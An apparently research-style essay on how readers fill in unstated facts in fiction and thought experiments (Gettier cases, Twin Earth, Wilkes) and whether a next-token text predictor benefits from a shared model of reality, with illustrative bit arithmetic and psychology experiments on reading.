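*Cartesian Counterfactuals* (1980), a note in the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, treats Lewis's sentence about kangaroos without tails as relative to an unstated "mini-theory" of the relevant parts of the world. This seems closer to what people do than comparing whole worlds. To complete a similar sentence, a predictor would likewise need some knowledge of mechanics and anatomy, but none of Australian politics. It may need neither for Lewis's own sentence, which philosophers have quoted so often that a model could complete it from memory.

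### What readers add to a Gettier case

A thought experiment uses a hypothetical to answer a question, often about a concept. *Thought Experiments*, in The Palgrave Encyclopedia of the Possible, distinguishes thought experiments from fantasies and daydreams by their aim of producing something like knowledge or understanding. Philosophers disagree about how imagination could do that. According to Gooding's *Thought experiments* (1998), rationalists think imagination lets people grasp laws of nature directly, while empiricists think thought experiments rely on hidden empirical information. If the empiricists are right, a thought experiment's conclusion depends on facts about the world that its author never wrote down.

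In 1963, Edmund Gettier published famous examples against the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Malmgren (2011), in *Rationalism and the Content of Intuitive Judgements*, uses a version about cars. Smith sees Jones drive a Ford to work, remembers that Jones always drove one in the past, and infers that someone in the office owns a Ford. But Jones's Ford was stolen, and the one he drives now is a rental. Brown, who works in the same office, does own a Ford. Smith therefore has good reason for his belief, but it is true only by luck. Most philosophers conclude that Smith doesn't know that someone in the office owns a Ford, and that the theory is therefore false.

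The written description doesn't guarantee this verdict. If Smith has good reason to think that he hallucinates people driving Fords, his belief isn't justified. If a trustworthy colleague has also told him that someone in the office owns a Ford, he does know it. Both additions are consistent with the description, but readers don't normally consider them. They assume that Smith's eyes and memory work normally, that people usually own the car they have driven to work for years, and that nobody has told Smith about Brown's car. Readers make this last assumption because they can tell what the example is for. It doesn't really come from ordinary life, since people in a real office might well talk about their cars.

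*Thought-experiment intuitions and truth in fiction* (Ichikawa and Jarvis, 2007) shows that one extra sentence can change whether a character's belief is justified. Joe sees from a wall clock that it is 10:15 and concludes that he has 15 minutes until Mr. Pumbleton expects him. The clock is 15 minutes slow, but because of a secretary's error Pumbleton doesn't expect him until 10:45, so Joe is right by luck. If the story adds that Joe ignored dozens of other clocks on the same wall, each showing a different time, his belief is no longer justified. A predictor should then change its guess about the verdict, which requires knowing that clocks showing different times can't all be right.

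### How to state what readers supply

Philosophers have tried to state exactly what someone claims in saying that Smith doesn't know. Let G(x, p) mean that a person x and a proposition p fit the written description of Smith and his belief. Let J(x, p) mean that x has a justified true belief in p, and K(x, p) that x knows p. The simplest proposal is that the description guarantees the verdict:

Necessarily, for all x and p, if G(x, p), then J(x, p) and not K(x, p)

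The Smith who has reason to distrust his eyes shows that this is false. Timothy Williamson therefore proposed the counterfactual that if someone fitted the description, that person would have a justified true belief without knowledge. Strange additions don't make this counterfactual false as long as they are remote from reality, just as the possibility of kangaroos with crutches doesn't make Lewis's claim about kangaroos false. In a magazine essay, Williamson argues that imagination can provide knowledge because it is "reality-directed". Imagining what would have happened if you had called someone yesterday takes much the same skills as predicting what will happen if you call tomorrow. If thought experiments work the same way, as Williamson thinks, that supports the claim that reality supplies what they leave unstated.

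Ichikawa and Jarvis object that facts about a real person could make Williamson's counterfactual false. Suppose that someone real fits the written description of Joe, but also ignored dozens of other clocks. The nearest world containing such a person is then the actual one, so the counterfactual is false. It would be odd if a stranger could ruin a classroom example in this way. They appeal instead to truth in fiction. On their account, readers take from the text a fuller story, in which Joe's situation is normal, and then judge that, necessarily, if things are like that, someone has a justified true belief without knowledge. Readers need everyday knowledge to get from the text to the story. Ichikawa and Jarvis compare it to a student's knowledge of English, which the student needs to follow a spoken argument but which isn't one of the argument's premises.

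Williamson (2009), in *Replies to Ichikawa, Martin and Weinberg*, accepts the risk but answers that a philosopher who discovers an unwanted case can easily add words to exclude it. Williamson also doubts that readers construct such a full story. In one of Ichikawa's examples, someone reads 8:28 from a clock that stopped exactly 24 hours earlier. Readers are surprised that this person might have known in advance that the clock had stopped, so they can't have consciously ruled it out. Perhaps they would rule it out if asked. But the same readers might add either that the person had no wristwatch or that it had stopped too, depending on which idea came up first, and one story can't include both.

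Malmgren rejects both accounts. If an uncle named Smith really fitted the description, but had reason to distrust his eyes, nobody would withdraw the verdict on Gettier's example. Malmgren concludes that the verdict claims only that a suitable case is possible:

Possibly, for some x and p, G(x, p) and J(x, p) and not K(x, p)

One possible case is enough to refute the theory.

Malmgren also argues that readers bring less of reality into a thought experiment than into realistic fiction. In *Hamlet*, water boils at 100°C and Ophelia can't move cups with her mind, but in the Gettier case, water might boil at 67°C and Smith might be able to move cups with his mind, because neither affects what he knows. The theory being tested determines what readers can add. They can suppose that killing Smith would cause a riot in which fifty people die, but not that he has another way of knowing about the Fords.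 If the question is whether to push a man in front of a trolley to save several others, they can't suppose that his death would cause a riot.

Thought experiments don't take everything unstated from reality, which is a problem for step 2 of the argument about prediction. It is less of a problem for step 3. The boiling point of water wouldn't change the wording of a Gettier case, while the facts that readers must get right are the ones that affect the verdict. Williamson, Malmgren, and Ichikawa and Jarvis disagree about how to describe readers' judgment, but they all accept that adding the wrong details would spoil the example.

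### Twin Earth

Sometimes a stipulation conflicts with facts that the author wants to keep. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. It behaves just like water, and people there call it "water". In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have had the same thoughts about the liquid they each called "water". Putnam held that the word still stood for a different substance on each planet, so what is in a speaker's head doesn't determine what the speaker's words mean.

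In the New Statesman's retelling (2025), Twin Earth is identical to Earth with a single exception, and its people drink XYZ. *Water and water on twin earth and the metaphysics of words* describes the people as molecule-for-molecule duplicates. These descriptions can't both be literally true, because more than half of an adult's weight is water, and people who drank XYZ all their lives would contain a great deal of it. The air would also be a problem, because plants on Earth produce oxygen by splitting water. The philosopher Jacquette treats Twin Earth as an exact physical duplicate only by interpreting Putnam charitably and discounting the difference in water.

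The slip doesn't ruin Putnam's argument, which would work as well with some metal that human bodies don't contain. But it shows that readers don't always work out the real consequences of a stipulation. A predictor that did might expect everyone on Twin Earth to be dead, although the next sentence describes them taking a bath. It would predict the text better if it changed only water's chemical formula and kept its behavior the same. This resembles Friend's approach to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a wild premise removes only the truths it conflicts with, except that Putnam's readers also overlook some of the conflicts.

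### Wilkes's objection

The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes raised a broader objection in *Real People* (1988). Philosophers who study personal identity sometimes imagine people who split in two like amoebas, and ask which of the resulting people, if either, is the original. Wilkes asked what kind of society these people live in. Can they predict or prevent a split? Do they marry? How would a university cope if it doubled in size every few days? Are pregnant women allowed to split? Wilkes thought the whole background was incomprehensible without answers to these questions. A laboratory experimenter has to control the conditions that might affect the result, and Wilkes held thought experiments to the same standard.

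One reply is that these examples don't need to describe a whole society, because philosophers use them to discover what people's concept of a person depends on. Wilkes and Marya Schechtman argued that cases in which a cerebrum moves from one body to another seem to support psychological theories of identity only because the cases lack detail. Beck defends these cases in *Transplant Thought-Experiments*.

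Wilkes's objection is serious for step 2, whatever its force against philosophers. If a change affects nearly everything, keeping the rest of reality the same gives no definite result. But Wilkes needed to know about marriage, universities and pregnancy to think of these questions. A predictor with the same knowledge could guess that a story about people who split in two will eventually raise the question of who gets the house, but it couldn't work out the answer, because the writer decides that.

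### "Assume nothing else changes"

A writer posing a hypothetical can tell readers to assume that nothing else changes. This makes knowledge of the real world more important, because readers have to use facts that the text doesn't list and know what causes what. If a city doubles its bus fares and nothing else changes, fewer people will presumably take the bus. A reader who took the instruction literally would keep the number of passengers the same and miss the main consequence.

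Williamson considered adding a similar clause to Gettier cases, saying that things are otherwise as one would expect. Ichikawa and Jarvis report that he had two complaints about it. What people expect depends on what the world happens to be like, so the clause wouldn't make the verdict a necessary truth. People also expect so many things that it is hard to be sure they are all possible together. If readers expect people on Twin Earth to drink XYZ and still have ordinary human bodies, those expectations can't both be true.

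More specific stipulations can make knowledge of the real world less important. If a trolley problem states that the man's body will certainly stop the trolley, readers don't need to know how heavy trolleys are, and those who do know have to ignore it. According to *Getting Gettier Straight*, Grundmann and Horvath found a way to modify a Gettier case so that strange additions can't spoil it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Intuition* explains that they add facts about the person's justification. Readers of such a version have less to fill in about Smith's eyesight or his colleagues. A probability exercise can go further, because once it stipulates a fair coin and independent tosses, the answer needs only mathematics. Most writers spell out much less than this, since full detail takes many words and readers usually understand without it.

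### Getting the consequences right

People who write hypotheticals usually want to get the consequences right, while novelists often don't need to. An engineer who asks what would happen if a bridge carried twice its normal load wants the true answer, and colleagues will object to a wrong one. A novelist can let the bridge hold to save the heroine. Doyle could make a snake climb down a rope in his story by writing that it did, but nothing Lewis wrote could change whether real kangaroos depend on their tails for balance. Williamson holds thought experiments to the same standard. He writes that only a very foolish philosopher would think their verdict on a tricky case in ethics couldn't be wrong because it was just how they envisaged the case.

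A model of reality should therefore help a predictor more consistently with hypotheticals than with fiction. How much it helps still depends on what authors believe, since Stalnaker's recipe starts from their beliefs. An engineer with the wrong figure for the strength of steel will write down the wrong load. Some authors also care more about persuading people than about being right. When a politician claims that the country would be rich if the other party had lost the last election, knowing the politician's party may help a predictor more than knowing economics.

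## What a text predictor gains from the shared background

Philosophers of fiction ask which facts hold in a story, but a predictor's loss depends only on the probability it gave to each word the author wrote. Connecting the two requires showing that reusing one model of the real world across stories is more efficient than building a new one for each, and that this model helps the predictor give the author's words higher probability.

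### One reality and many small changes

A predictor could in principle learn new rules for every story, covering what fire does there, what people want, and whether objects stay where someone left them. Defenders of the argument say it is much simpler to keep one set of rules and note how each story differs from it. Writers seem to work this way. Someone who invents a fantasy, tells a lie or considers a hypothetical changes a few things, and the audience couldn't follow if it had to learn everything else from scratch.

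Some made-up figures show how the saving grows. Let the size of a model be the number of bits it takes to write the model down. Suppose a model of everyday reality takes 1,000,000 bits, and a list of one story's departures from it takes 200. A separate model made for a single story takes only 50,000 bits, because one story involves a small part of the world. For n stories, the two methods cost:

shared model: 1,000,000 + 200n

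separate models: 50,000n

At 20 stories, separate models still take slightly fewer bits than sharing the background, 1,000,000 against 1,004,000. From the 21st story on, sharing takes fewer, starting at 1,004,200 bits against 1,050,000. By the thousandth story, sharing takes 1.2 million bits and separate models take 50 million.

Whether sharing a model saves bits depends on how far the stories depart from reality. If W is the size of the shared model, s the size of a separate model for one story and d the size of a story's departures, sharing takes fewer bits once the number of stories, n, is larger than W/(s − d). For fantasy that needs 40,000 bits of departures per book, that happens at the 101st book. If listing the ordinary rules that a dream narrative breaks takes more than 50,000 bits, the size of a separate model, sharing never saves bits.

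Few works go that far. *The Gostak*, a text adventure, replaces so many ordinary words with invented ones that players have to compile their own dictionary, but its sentences still follow English grammar, and its world still contains places, objects and things to do with them. Greg Egan's *Orthogonal* novels take place in a universe whose physics differs from ours by one sign in an equation about space and time. That change takes very few bits to state, but Egan needed three books to work through the consequences. A departure can therefore take few bits to describe and still require a great deal of calculation, which the figures above don't include.

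The comparison also overstates the benefit of sharing, because separate models are not a realistic alternative. Suppose a story is 5,000 tokens long and a predictor's loss is 4 bits per token, or 20,000 bits in total. A 50,000-bit model made for that story alone would take more bits than it could save, even if it predicted every token perfectly. A predictor therefore has to use something learned from other texts. That could be a model of reality, knowledge of how storytellers behave, or a very large collection of word associations, and the arithmetic gives no reason to think it is a model of reality rather than one of the others.

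Simplicity favors rules that a predictor can reuse, whether they are true or false. Suppose the conventions of vampire fiction take 3,000 bits to write down, and each of 5,000 vampire novels would otherwise need 100 bits to state the ones it uses. Storing the conventions once saves 497,000 bits. A predictor may have no reason to store them differently from real facts that matter only in some texts, such as the English inheritance laws that drive the plots of Jane Austen's novels. Simplicity favors knowledge of the real world only because that knowledge is the most reusable.

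A network has a fixed number of adjustable internal numbers and a limited amount of text to learn from, so a rule that works in many texts has an advantage over one that works in a single text. But training has no explicit penalty for each bit the network stores, and nobody can work out an exact one from this advantage. News reports, manuals and letters depend on the same facts about fire and hunger as fiction does. A predictor trained on all of them may already have the shared model when it reaches a story, and the story then adds only its 200 bits. This makes it more likely that the predictor uses a model of reality when it predicts fiction, and less likely that it learned that model from fiction.

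### The missing cookies

Defenders also use simplicity to argue that a predictor will distinguish facts from beliefs. In their example, a mother bakes cookies, and her children all go into the kitchen to eat them, not knowing that their father has already finished the cookies.

In the example, all the children believe there are cookies in the kitchen, but a good predictor will predict that they find none. The example is a reply to people who think that a model trained on human text can contain only a pooled human opinion on each subject, adjusted to suit the speaker.

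A skeptic can answer that the predictor needs to know only what the storyteller believes. Defenders reply that this would be harder to learn, because the predictor would have to learn the same thing separately for novels, letters, plays and short vignettes. These forms can also be nested, as when a novel contains a letter that describes a play in which a character lies. A single notion of what is true, which can differ from what anyone believes, works at every level.

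This is a good argument that predictors benefit from separating fact from belief, but it leaves open which facts they need. The same separation would be useful in a story where eaten cookies grow back when nobody is looking. To predict that there are no cookies left in the kitchen, the predictor also has to know that eaten cookies don't grow back, and the shared model of reality supplies that fact.

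### Facts that change words and facts that don't

Suppose that knowing some fact raises the probability a predictor gives to the right word from 0.1 to 0.8. The loss on that word falls from about 3.3 bits to about 0.3, a saving of log₂(0.8/0.1) = 3 bits. If another fact leaves the probability of every word where it was, it saves log₂ 1 = 0 bits, however important the fact may be. More generally, if p₀ is the probability a predictor gives a word without a certain fact and p₁ the probability it gives with it, the value of the fact is

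the sum of log₂(p₁/p₀) over all the words in the text

A fact that takes 60 bits to store and saves 3 bits each time it is relevant is worth storing only if it is relevant more than 20 times. Irrelevant truths, such as the existence of the Higgs boson in the world of *Candide*, are never worth storing just to predict fiction.

Real-world facts sometimes mislead a predictor of fiction, but they can still help on balance. A predictor that has learned that water freezes will give a lower probability to "silver" in a tale where the water turns to silver overnight. If that probability falls from 0.02 to 0.005, the fact adds 2 bits to the loss on that word. If the same fact saves 3 bits in each ordinary winter, and there are nine of those for each enchanted one, it saves 27 bits for every 2 it loses. Fiction can depart from reality fairly often before real facts stop being useful, as long as the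 departures don't all concern the same fact.

The facts that help predict a story's words are mostly those at the level of detail authors write in. Suppose smugglers in a novel pull their boat up to the water's edge at high tide and come back six hours later. A predictor should expect them to find the boat stranded far from the water. It needs to know roughly how long the tide takes to go out, but not that the moon's gravity causes tides. If the novelist mentions a full moon and an unusually high tide, the connection with the moon becomes useful, though the equations behind it probably never will.

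Authors also choose what to mention. *The Bleeding Mind*, an essay on the characters that language models play, points out that most of what people experience is irrelevant detail, nearly all of which writers of both fiction and non-fiction leave out. A sailor on a real beach sees thousands of pebbles and hears a dog that has no bearing on his life. In a novel, the dog would probably matter to the plot, perhaps because it belongs to a customs officer. A predictor trained on stories therefore gets a lot of training on the parts of the world that bear on what people want and fear, and very little on the rest.

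### The world or the author's picture of it

A fact about the world can affect the words of a story only through what the author thinks, remembers or looks up. Whether this matters depends on how accurate the author's beliefs about the world are, as novels about the Titanic show.

Suppose a novelist has a passenger jump from the sinking ship. The sea that night was about two degrees below zero Celsius, and people in water that cold soon lose the use of their hands. The novelist knows this, so the passenger can't hold on to a rope. A predictor would have the same prediction loss whether it modeled what cold water does to hands or what novelists think it does, so the passage favors neither model.

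Clive Cussler's *Raise the Titanic!* (1976), in which a salvage team raises the whole ship, depends on a mistake. Some survivors said they had seen the Titanic break apart, but the British inquiry of 1912 concluded that the ship sank in one piece, and most people accepted this. In 1985, an expedition found the wreck in two main pieces. Suppose that when a diver in such a novel first sees the hull, the next word is "intact". A predictor using the true state of the wreck might give that word a probability of 0.1, while one using the common belief of the time might give it 0.8. Using the common belief saves 3 bits, the same as a true belief would save if it raised the probability of a word by the same amount. The Mutual Belief Principle is therefore the better guide for a predictor whenever an author shares the errors of the time.

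A novelist who has researched the Titanic will write that the ship struck the iceberg at 11:40 at night and sank at about 2:20 the next morning. Few people could give those times from memory, so a model of common belief would not help much in predicting them. The predictor needs the actual times, which reached the novel through people who were on the ship or investigated the sinking. In this case, the predictor gains from modeling the world, or at least the record of it. The record can also be wrong, since equally careful research in 1976 would have wrongly supported the view that the ship sank in one piece.

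Text is most closely connected to the world when people write down what they have just observed. A diarist can copy the temperature from a thermometer without having predicted it. To predict the number, a model has to work out the likely temperature from the place, the season and the previous entries, which is harder than reading a thermometer. Novelists seldom write like this, but logbooks, letters and news reports contain many such details, and novels about real events include some of them.

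Stories set in the future are at the other extreme. If a story includes a newspaper article dated March 2050, someone wrote that article years before 2050. A predictor that continues it well will produce what a present-day author imagines about 2050, along with the plot devices such authors like. A model might instead treat the article as real journalism and extend trends it has learned from articles written over many years. But its training did not score those predictions against what happens in 2050.

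### Do authors' errors cancel out?

One reply to the objection about authors is that they make different mistakes but all live in the same world. Suppose 1,000 authors each write a scene that depends on the same fact. Seven hundred have it right, and the other 300 divide evenly among six errors, so only 50 make each one. A predictor with no other information about an author should predict that the author has the fact right. If it has to predict many authors, it can store the fact once and record which authors are likely to get it wrong. This applies the shared-model argument again, treating authors' beliefs as small changes to a model of reality. Such a predictor could store the fact that the Titanic broke apart and also record that a novelist in 1976 probably thought it hadn't.

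This reply fails when most authors make the same mistake. In thrillers, a cloth soaked in chloroform makes people unconscious within seconds, although in reality it takes several minutes. Many thriller writers presumably learned this from other thrillers, so their errors don't cancel out. A predictor could store either the real pharmacology or the thriller version as its default and treat the other as an exception. The default with fewer exceptions takes less storage, and on a single question like chloroform, that could easily be the error. Across a whole subject, the truth has an advantage, because a few rules about how bodies or falling objects behave yield thousands of correct predictions, while most popular errors have to be stored one at a time.

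Informed opinion is harder to tell apart from reality than popular error is, because it agrees with reality on most things that people have been able to check. Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, quotes the worry that a model may contain features for things like "true according to smart humans", and that telling these apart from a feature for "true" may be as hard as the original problem. Dearnaley suggests that one warning sign is a system using an estimate of how smart the questioner is to decide what to answer, and not just how to phrase it. Farquhar and colleagues expect that future label-free methods will still face a similar difficulty in distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

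Text can show the difference between informed opinion and reality when the opinion changes. A body of text from before and after 1985, when the wreck of the Titanic was found, contains accounts of the ship sinking intact and accounts of it breaking apart. A predictor benefits from knowing which is true and when people found out. But if everyone is wrong about something and nobody ever discovers the error, knowing the truth may not help predict any sentence.

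### Modeling what the author saw

Another reply is that a good model of an author may have to include a model of the world the author was looking at. The reasoning is easier to follow in symbols. Let b stand for what the author might believe and w for how the world might be. If the words depend on the world only through the author's beliefs, then

p(word) = Σ p(word | b) × p(b), summed over every b

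p(b) = Σ p(b | w) × p(w), summed over every w

The top line has no term for the state of the world, which is the skeptic's point. But the predictor still needs p(b), the probability that the author holds a certain belief, and the bottom line calculates it from the state of the world, w. This is useful only if p(b | w) varies with w, meaning that the author would have believed something else if the world had been different. The diarist would have written a different number on a warmer day. But someone who bases a chloroform scene on old thrillers would have written the same scene whatever chloroform really did, so for that scene the predictor should model the old thrillers.

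Even predicting a character's mistaken belief can require a model of the world. Suppose a character sees a sheet on a washing line by moonlight and takes it for a ghost. A predictor has to keep track of the sheet to predict when the character screams and what the others find when they bring a lantern. The author invented the sheet and the mistake, but relied on real knowledge of how pale cloth looks at night and how frightened people see things.

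The reply is therefore strongest for subjects that authors know from their own experience. Nearly every novelist has been cold, hungry and embarrassed, and has spent time in a kitchen. They would write about these things differently if they were different in real life. Far fewer novelists have been shot or defused a bomb, so on those subjects a predictor of fiction may gain more by modeling other fiction than by modeling the real world.

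### Could word associations do the same work?

The saving is 3 bits only if the predictor would otherwise give the right word a probability of 0.1. A predictor that had learned only which words tend to occur together might already give it 0.6. Knowing the fact as well would then raise the probability to 0.8, saving only about 0.4 bits. In ordinary sentences, a predictor with no model of the world can get most of the reward that seemed to come from having one.

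The difference is larger where associations favor the wrong word, as when the witch moves her bucket from the snow to the stove. If associations give the right word a probability of 0.05 there and a model of the situation gives it 0.8, the model saves 4 bits, as much as it saves on about ten ordinary sentences. Such cases are also hard to handle by memorizing more phrases. If the bucket can stand in any of ten places and the witch moves it five times, there are 100,000 possible sequences, and a table would need an entry for each. A predictor that tracks where she last put the bucket needs only one rule.

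Arithmetic is a clearer example. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that people learned addition partly because only the mechanism of addition correctly predicted the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". The essay calls this oversimplified, and a child could memorize that particular sum as a phrase. But there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and the method of carrying digits works for all of them. Exactness helps less in predicting stories, because a sum has one right answer while a character who opens a door can see any number of things. A rough guess about a story therefore usually loses little accuracy.

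Calling a language model a pattern matcher doesn't settle whether it models the real world, though people sometimes treat it as if it did. *Against LLM Reductionism* recalls a machine learning researcher who described GPT-2, an early language model, as a brute-force pattern matcher that blends up the internet. The blogger Scott Alexander was tempted to reply that the description also fit the researcher's mother. The word "pattern" covers facts about the world, such as water freezing when it gets cold enough, as well as which words often occur together.

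In *Epicycles All The Way Down*, Krishnan generalizes the objection. Language models infer a program that fits their data, but it may not be the one people had in mind. Krishnan asks how diverse the examples would have to be to eliminate the wrong rules and, without claiming a proof, suggests starting from a theorem by Gold about learners that see only positive examples. According to the theorem, if the set of possible rules is rich enough, no method is guaranteed to eventually settle on the exact rule that produced the examples. The theorem does not show that learners usually fail.

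Fiction may supply some of the diversity that Krishnan asks about, because storytellers put familiar things in unfamiliar combinations. A story might place a bucket of snow beside a stove or have a cook pretend to be a duke, combinations that seldom appear in weather reports or instruction manuals. A predictor that relies only on associations between words may fail on them. But stories also contain shortcuts that could help it predict the text without a model of the world.

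*The Bleeding Mind* gives an example of such a shortcut. Alice says she is going to bake a cake and goes to the kitchen. Bob suddenly feels guilty about the omelette he had that morning. Alice opens the fridge. A reader infers that Alice expects to find eggs, that Bob thinks there aren't enough, and that Bob is right. In real life, Alice's next words would depend on what she expected and what she found, and Bob's private thought would not affect them. But a predictor can infer that the author mentioned the omelette for a purpose, and that one of the few purposes it could serve is to upset Alice's plans. Writers call this principle Chekhov's gun, after the playwright's advice that a gun on the wall in one act should go off in a later one. The essay calls it overkill to track Alice's beliefs, Bob's beliefs and the actual fridge when this cue is available. It argues that a predictor may eventually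 learn to do so anyway, if that works better across its training text, but that such cues make this harder to learn.

The same shortcut works on the story about the cookies, since an author who mentions that the father has eaten them probably wants the children to be disappointed. Predicting an empty kitchen is therefore weak evidence that a model separates facts from beliefs. The shortcut lets a model make this prediction without tracking what each character knows, but it still depends on background knowledge. To connect an omelette with a cake, the model must use the facts that both are made with eggs and that an egg someone has eaten is no longer in the fridge.

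Some stories are harder to predict from cues alone. *The Useful Idea of Truth* describes the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to test whether a child understands the difference between belief and reality. Sally hides a marble and leaves, and then Anne moves it. When Sally comes back, she will look where she left it. The moved marble and the eaten cookies are similar cues, but what happens next depends on Sally's belief in the first story and on what is in the kitchen in the second. An author can also keep the cue and change the facts. Suppose Bob feels guilty about his omelette and puts a fresh box of eggs in the fridge before Alice gets there. A predictor that relies only on his guilt will still predict that she is disappointed, while one that keeps track of the fridge will predict a cake.

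## Experiments on how people read and invent stories

Philosophers mostly rely on their own sense of what is true in a story. Psychologists have put similar questions to groups of readers, timed them as they read, and asked people to draw alien animals or judge how hard a magic spell would be. The results matter for predicting fiction because authors are people too and write for readers like these, so they can leave out whatever readers will reliably supply.

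### Which unmentioned facts readers carry over

In 2009, Weisberg and Goodstein had people read three short stories, ranging from wholly realistic to very unrealistic, and then judge whether certain real-world facts also held in each story's world. The stories mentioned none of these facts, and none had any bearing on the characters or events. Some were mathematical (2 + 2 = 4), some were scientific (people have hearts), some were social conventions (it is rude to pick one's nose), and some were contingent facts, which could easily have been otherwise (Washington, D.C., is the capital of the United States).

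Friend, who cites the experiment in support of the Reality Assumption, reports that readers took about three quarters of the mathematical and scientific facts to hold in the realistic story. In the other two stories, they kept about three quarters of the mathematical facts but only about half of the scientific ones. Even in the least realistic story, they kept more than a quarter of the conventions. Overall, readers were more likely to keep a fact if it was less contingent and if the story was closer to reality.

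Three quarters seems low for a realistic story. Nothing in the story conflicted with arithmetic or anatomy, so under the Reality Assumption all of those facts hold in it. Presumably few participants believed the characters had no hearts. Some may have thought they were being asked whether a fact was part of the story, which is closer to Stock's view that only facts relevant to a work hold in it. We can't tell from the percentages which question people were answering.

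These facts were chosen to make no difference to the stories, so knowing them would have saved a predictor roughly zero bits on those three texts. The order in which readers gave up facts is more useful. Readers kept arithmetic in every story, gave up some science as the stories became stranger, and were least inclined to keep facts that could easily have been different. If authors have the same habits, a predictor can rely on arithmetic almost anywhere in fiction but should be less sure of facts such as which city is a country's capital.

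Some evidence suggests that imagination has similar limits. Gong and Shtulman (2021), in *The Plausible Impossible*, cite a finding by Barnes and Black that people have more trouble imagining a world where 5 + 7 no longer equals 12 than one where woolly mammoths terrorize Las Vegas. Authors presumably write less often about things they find hard to imagine.

### Real people and places in novels

Readers might assume that general laws hold in a novel without assuming that any particular person exists in it. Ryan's discussion of *Don Quixote* suggested this kind of difference, since a reader can be sure that guests pay innkeepers without being sure that a story contains inns.

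Salomon and Rips (2016), in *The Permeability of Fictional Worlds*, asked 30 people about seven novels and some political leaders of the same period whom the novels never mention. For example, they asked whether Calvin Coolidge would exist in the world of Jay Gatsby, and whether Gatsby would exist in the world of Coolidge. Being in the same world meant that the two could at least in theory meet. Participants said yes 67% of the time when asked whether a real person would exist in a novel's world, but only 38% of the time when asked whether a character would exist in the real world. They also said yes more often when the leader and the character came from the same country (59%) than when they didn't (46%). The leader's fame made no difference.

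Matching the era mattered much more. In a second experiment, 32 participants agreed 82% of the time that a leader and a character from the same era could share a world, and 26% of the time when their eras differed. For example, Robert E. Lee could appear in *Gone with the Wind*, but Franklin Roosevelt probably couldn't.

In *How Do We Regard Fictional People?* (2023), the same psychologists, Salomon-Amend and Rips, later checked whether the difference between the two directions came from the wording of the questions. They gave participants passages from four novels and asked the same kinds of question, then told them to imagine that each passage came from a real person's diary. Among the 51 people whose answers they kept, the direction of the question mattered much less for the diaries, as expected if the difference depends on one of the two people being fictional. In another experiment with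 103 people, changing "would exist" to "is" barely affected the overall rate of yes answers.

People also add real things to a novel without prompting. Salomon-Amend and Rips asked 40 more participants to imagine living in the world of each novel and to list four people and four places they would know about. Participants classed 35% of the 699 usable answers as real. Some of these were particular people or places, such as Charles Dickens and the grounds of Buckingham Palace. Others were things any such setting would contain, such as a cobbler or the local hospital, so the 35% overstates how many particular people and places participants carried over.

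The yes answers in the other direction are harder to interpret. In the 2023 experiment on eras, participants put a fictional character into a real politician's world on more than 40% of trials, although the participants included in the analysis could correctly identify which names were fictional. Salomon-Amend and Rips think that a very realistic character can lead people to say the character exists in the real world. Some participants may instead have been judging mainly whether the two people's times and places matched. Either way, people seem to use a novel's setting to decide what it could contain.

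A predictor can use the setting in the same way. *Jane Eyre* never mentions Queen Victoria, so her existence has little direct effect on the book's wording. But if a character in a story set in London in 1890 proposes a toast to the monarch, the next words should be "the Queen". Predicting them requires a particular, contingent fact, which affects the text because the story is set where and when it was true. A predictor can't use the setting this way when the story takes place in an invented kingdom. Salomon-Amend and Rips chose realistic novels because they expected people to be less willing to place real individuals in fantasy and science fiction. One of their participants made the same exception for worlds like that of *The Lord of the Rings*.

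### Emotions the text doesn't name

Someone who says that Victoria exists in Jane Eyre's world may have thought about it only because a psychologist asked. In 1992, Gernsbacher, Goldsmith and Robertson studied what readers infer without being asked. In one of their stories, Tom visits the shop where his friend Joe works and steals money from the till. Tom later learns that Joe has lost his job because of the missing money, but the story leaves out how Tom feels.

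Participants then read that it would be weeks before Tom's guilt subsided, or read the same sentence with a different emotion, such as pride or shyness. They read the sentence faster when it named guilt. In the first experiment, the wrong emotion was roughly the opposite of the right one, so readers might have sensed only that Tom felt bad. In the second, the wrong emotion was also unpleasant, and it still slowed them down.

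A third experiment tested whether readers worked out Tom's guilt only when they reached the final sentence. Participants read the stories without that sentence and had to pronounce a printed word as quickly as possible, which doesn't require understanding anything about Tom. They were slower to pronounce emotion words that didn't fit the story. Friend takes this to show that readers' knowledge of emotions was already active. In 1994, Haenggi, Gernsbacher and Bolliger repeated the sentence-reading result for emotions and found a similar result for where things are in a story. The pattern was the same for skilled and unskilled readers, and for more and less empathetic ones.

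In *How automatically do readers infer fictional characters' emotional states?*, Gernsbacher, Hallada and Robertson propose that when a character learns that a best friend has been fired for something the character did, the story activates what readers already know about how a person feels in that situation.

Gygax, Tapiero and Carruzzo (2007), in *Emotion inferences during reading comprehension*, argue that a fast reading time may only mean that a sentence was easy to fit to the story once the reader saw it, and that experimenters need extra controls to distinguish this from an earlier inference. This objection applies less to the pronunciation experiment. *Effects of Valence and Emotional Intensity on the Comprehension and Memorization of Texts* recounts an experiment in which readers took equally long over a sentence naming a specific emotion, a synonym for it, or a broadly similar emotion,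 so readers may infer that Tom feels something like guilt without inferring guilt specifically.

Readers knew about guilt from their own lives before they read about Tom, but a language model trained only on text has to learn about it from other people's descriptions. The fact that people infer guilt automatically therefore doesn't show that a model trained on the same stories must do so. It might learn only that the word "guilt" often follows a theft from a friend.

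But the experiments do show why authors can leave guilt unstated. If Tom crosses the street to avoid Joe in the next scene, or insists on paying for Joe's lunch, readers who have inferred Tom's guilt will understand why without an explanation. A model can predict both actions if it has learned how guilt affects behavior, but not if it has learned only that "stole" is linked to "guilt".

### Worlds where time runs differently

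Alan Lightman's novel *Einstein's Dreams* describes villages where time doesn't work as it does in reality. In one, time flows backward, and in another, everyone knows when the world will end. In *Verification of Statements about Story Worlds That Deviate from Normal Conceptions*, Graesser, Kassler and colleagues (1998) had college students read chapters of the book and judge statements about the villages as true or false. Some statements repeated the text and others had to be inferred from it. Both kinds included some statements that fit ordinary ideas about time and some that fit only the village's version.

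Students with more literary expertise recognized the strange statements from the text better than the ordinary ones, probably because oddities stand out in memory. Students who read fast and had less expertise recognized the ordinary statements better, as if they had passed over the oddities or suppressed them, and they remembered the village as more normal than Lightman had described it.

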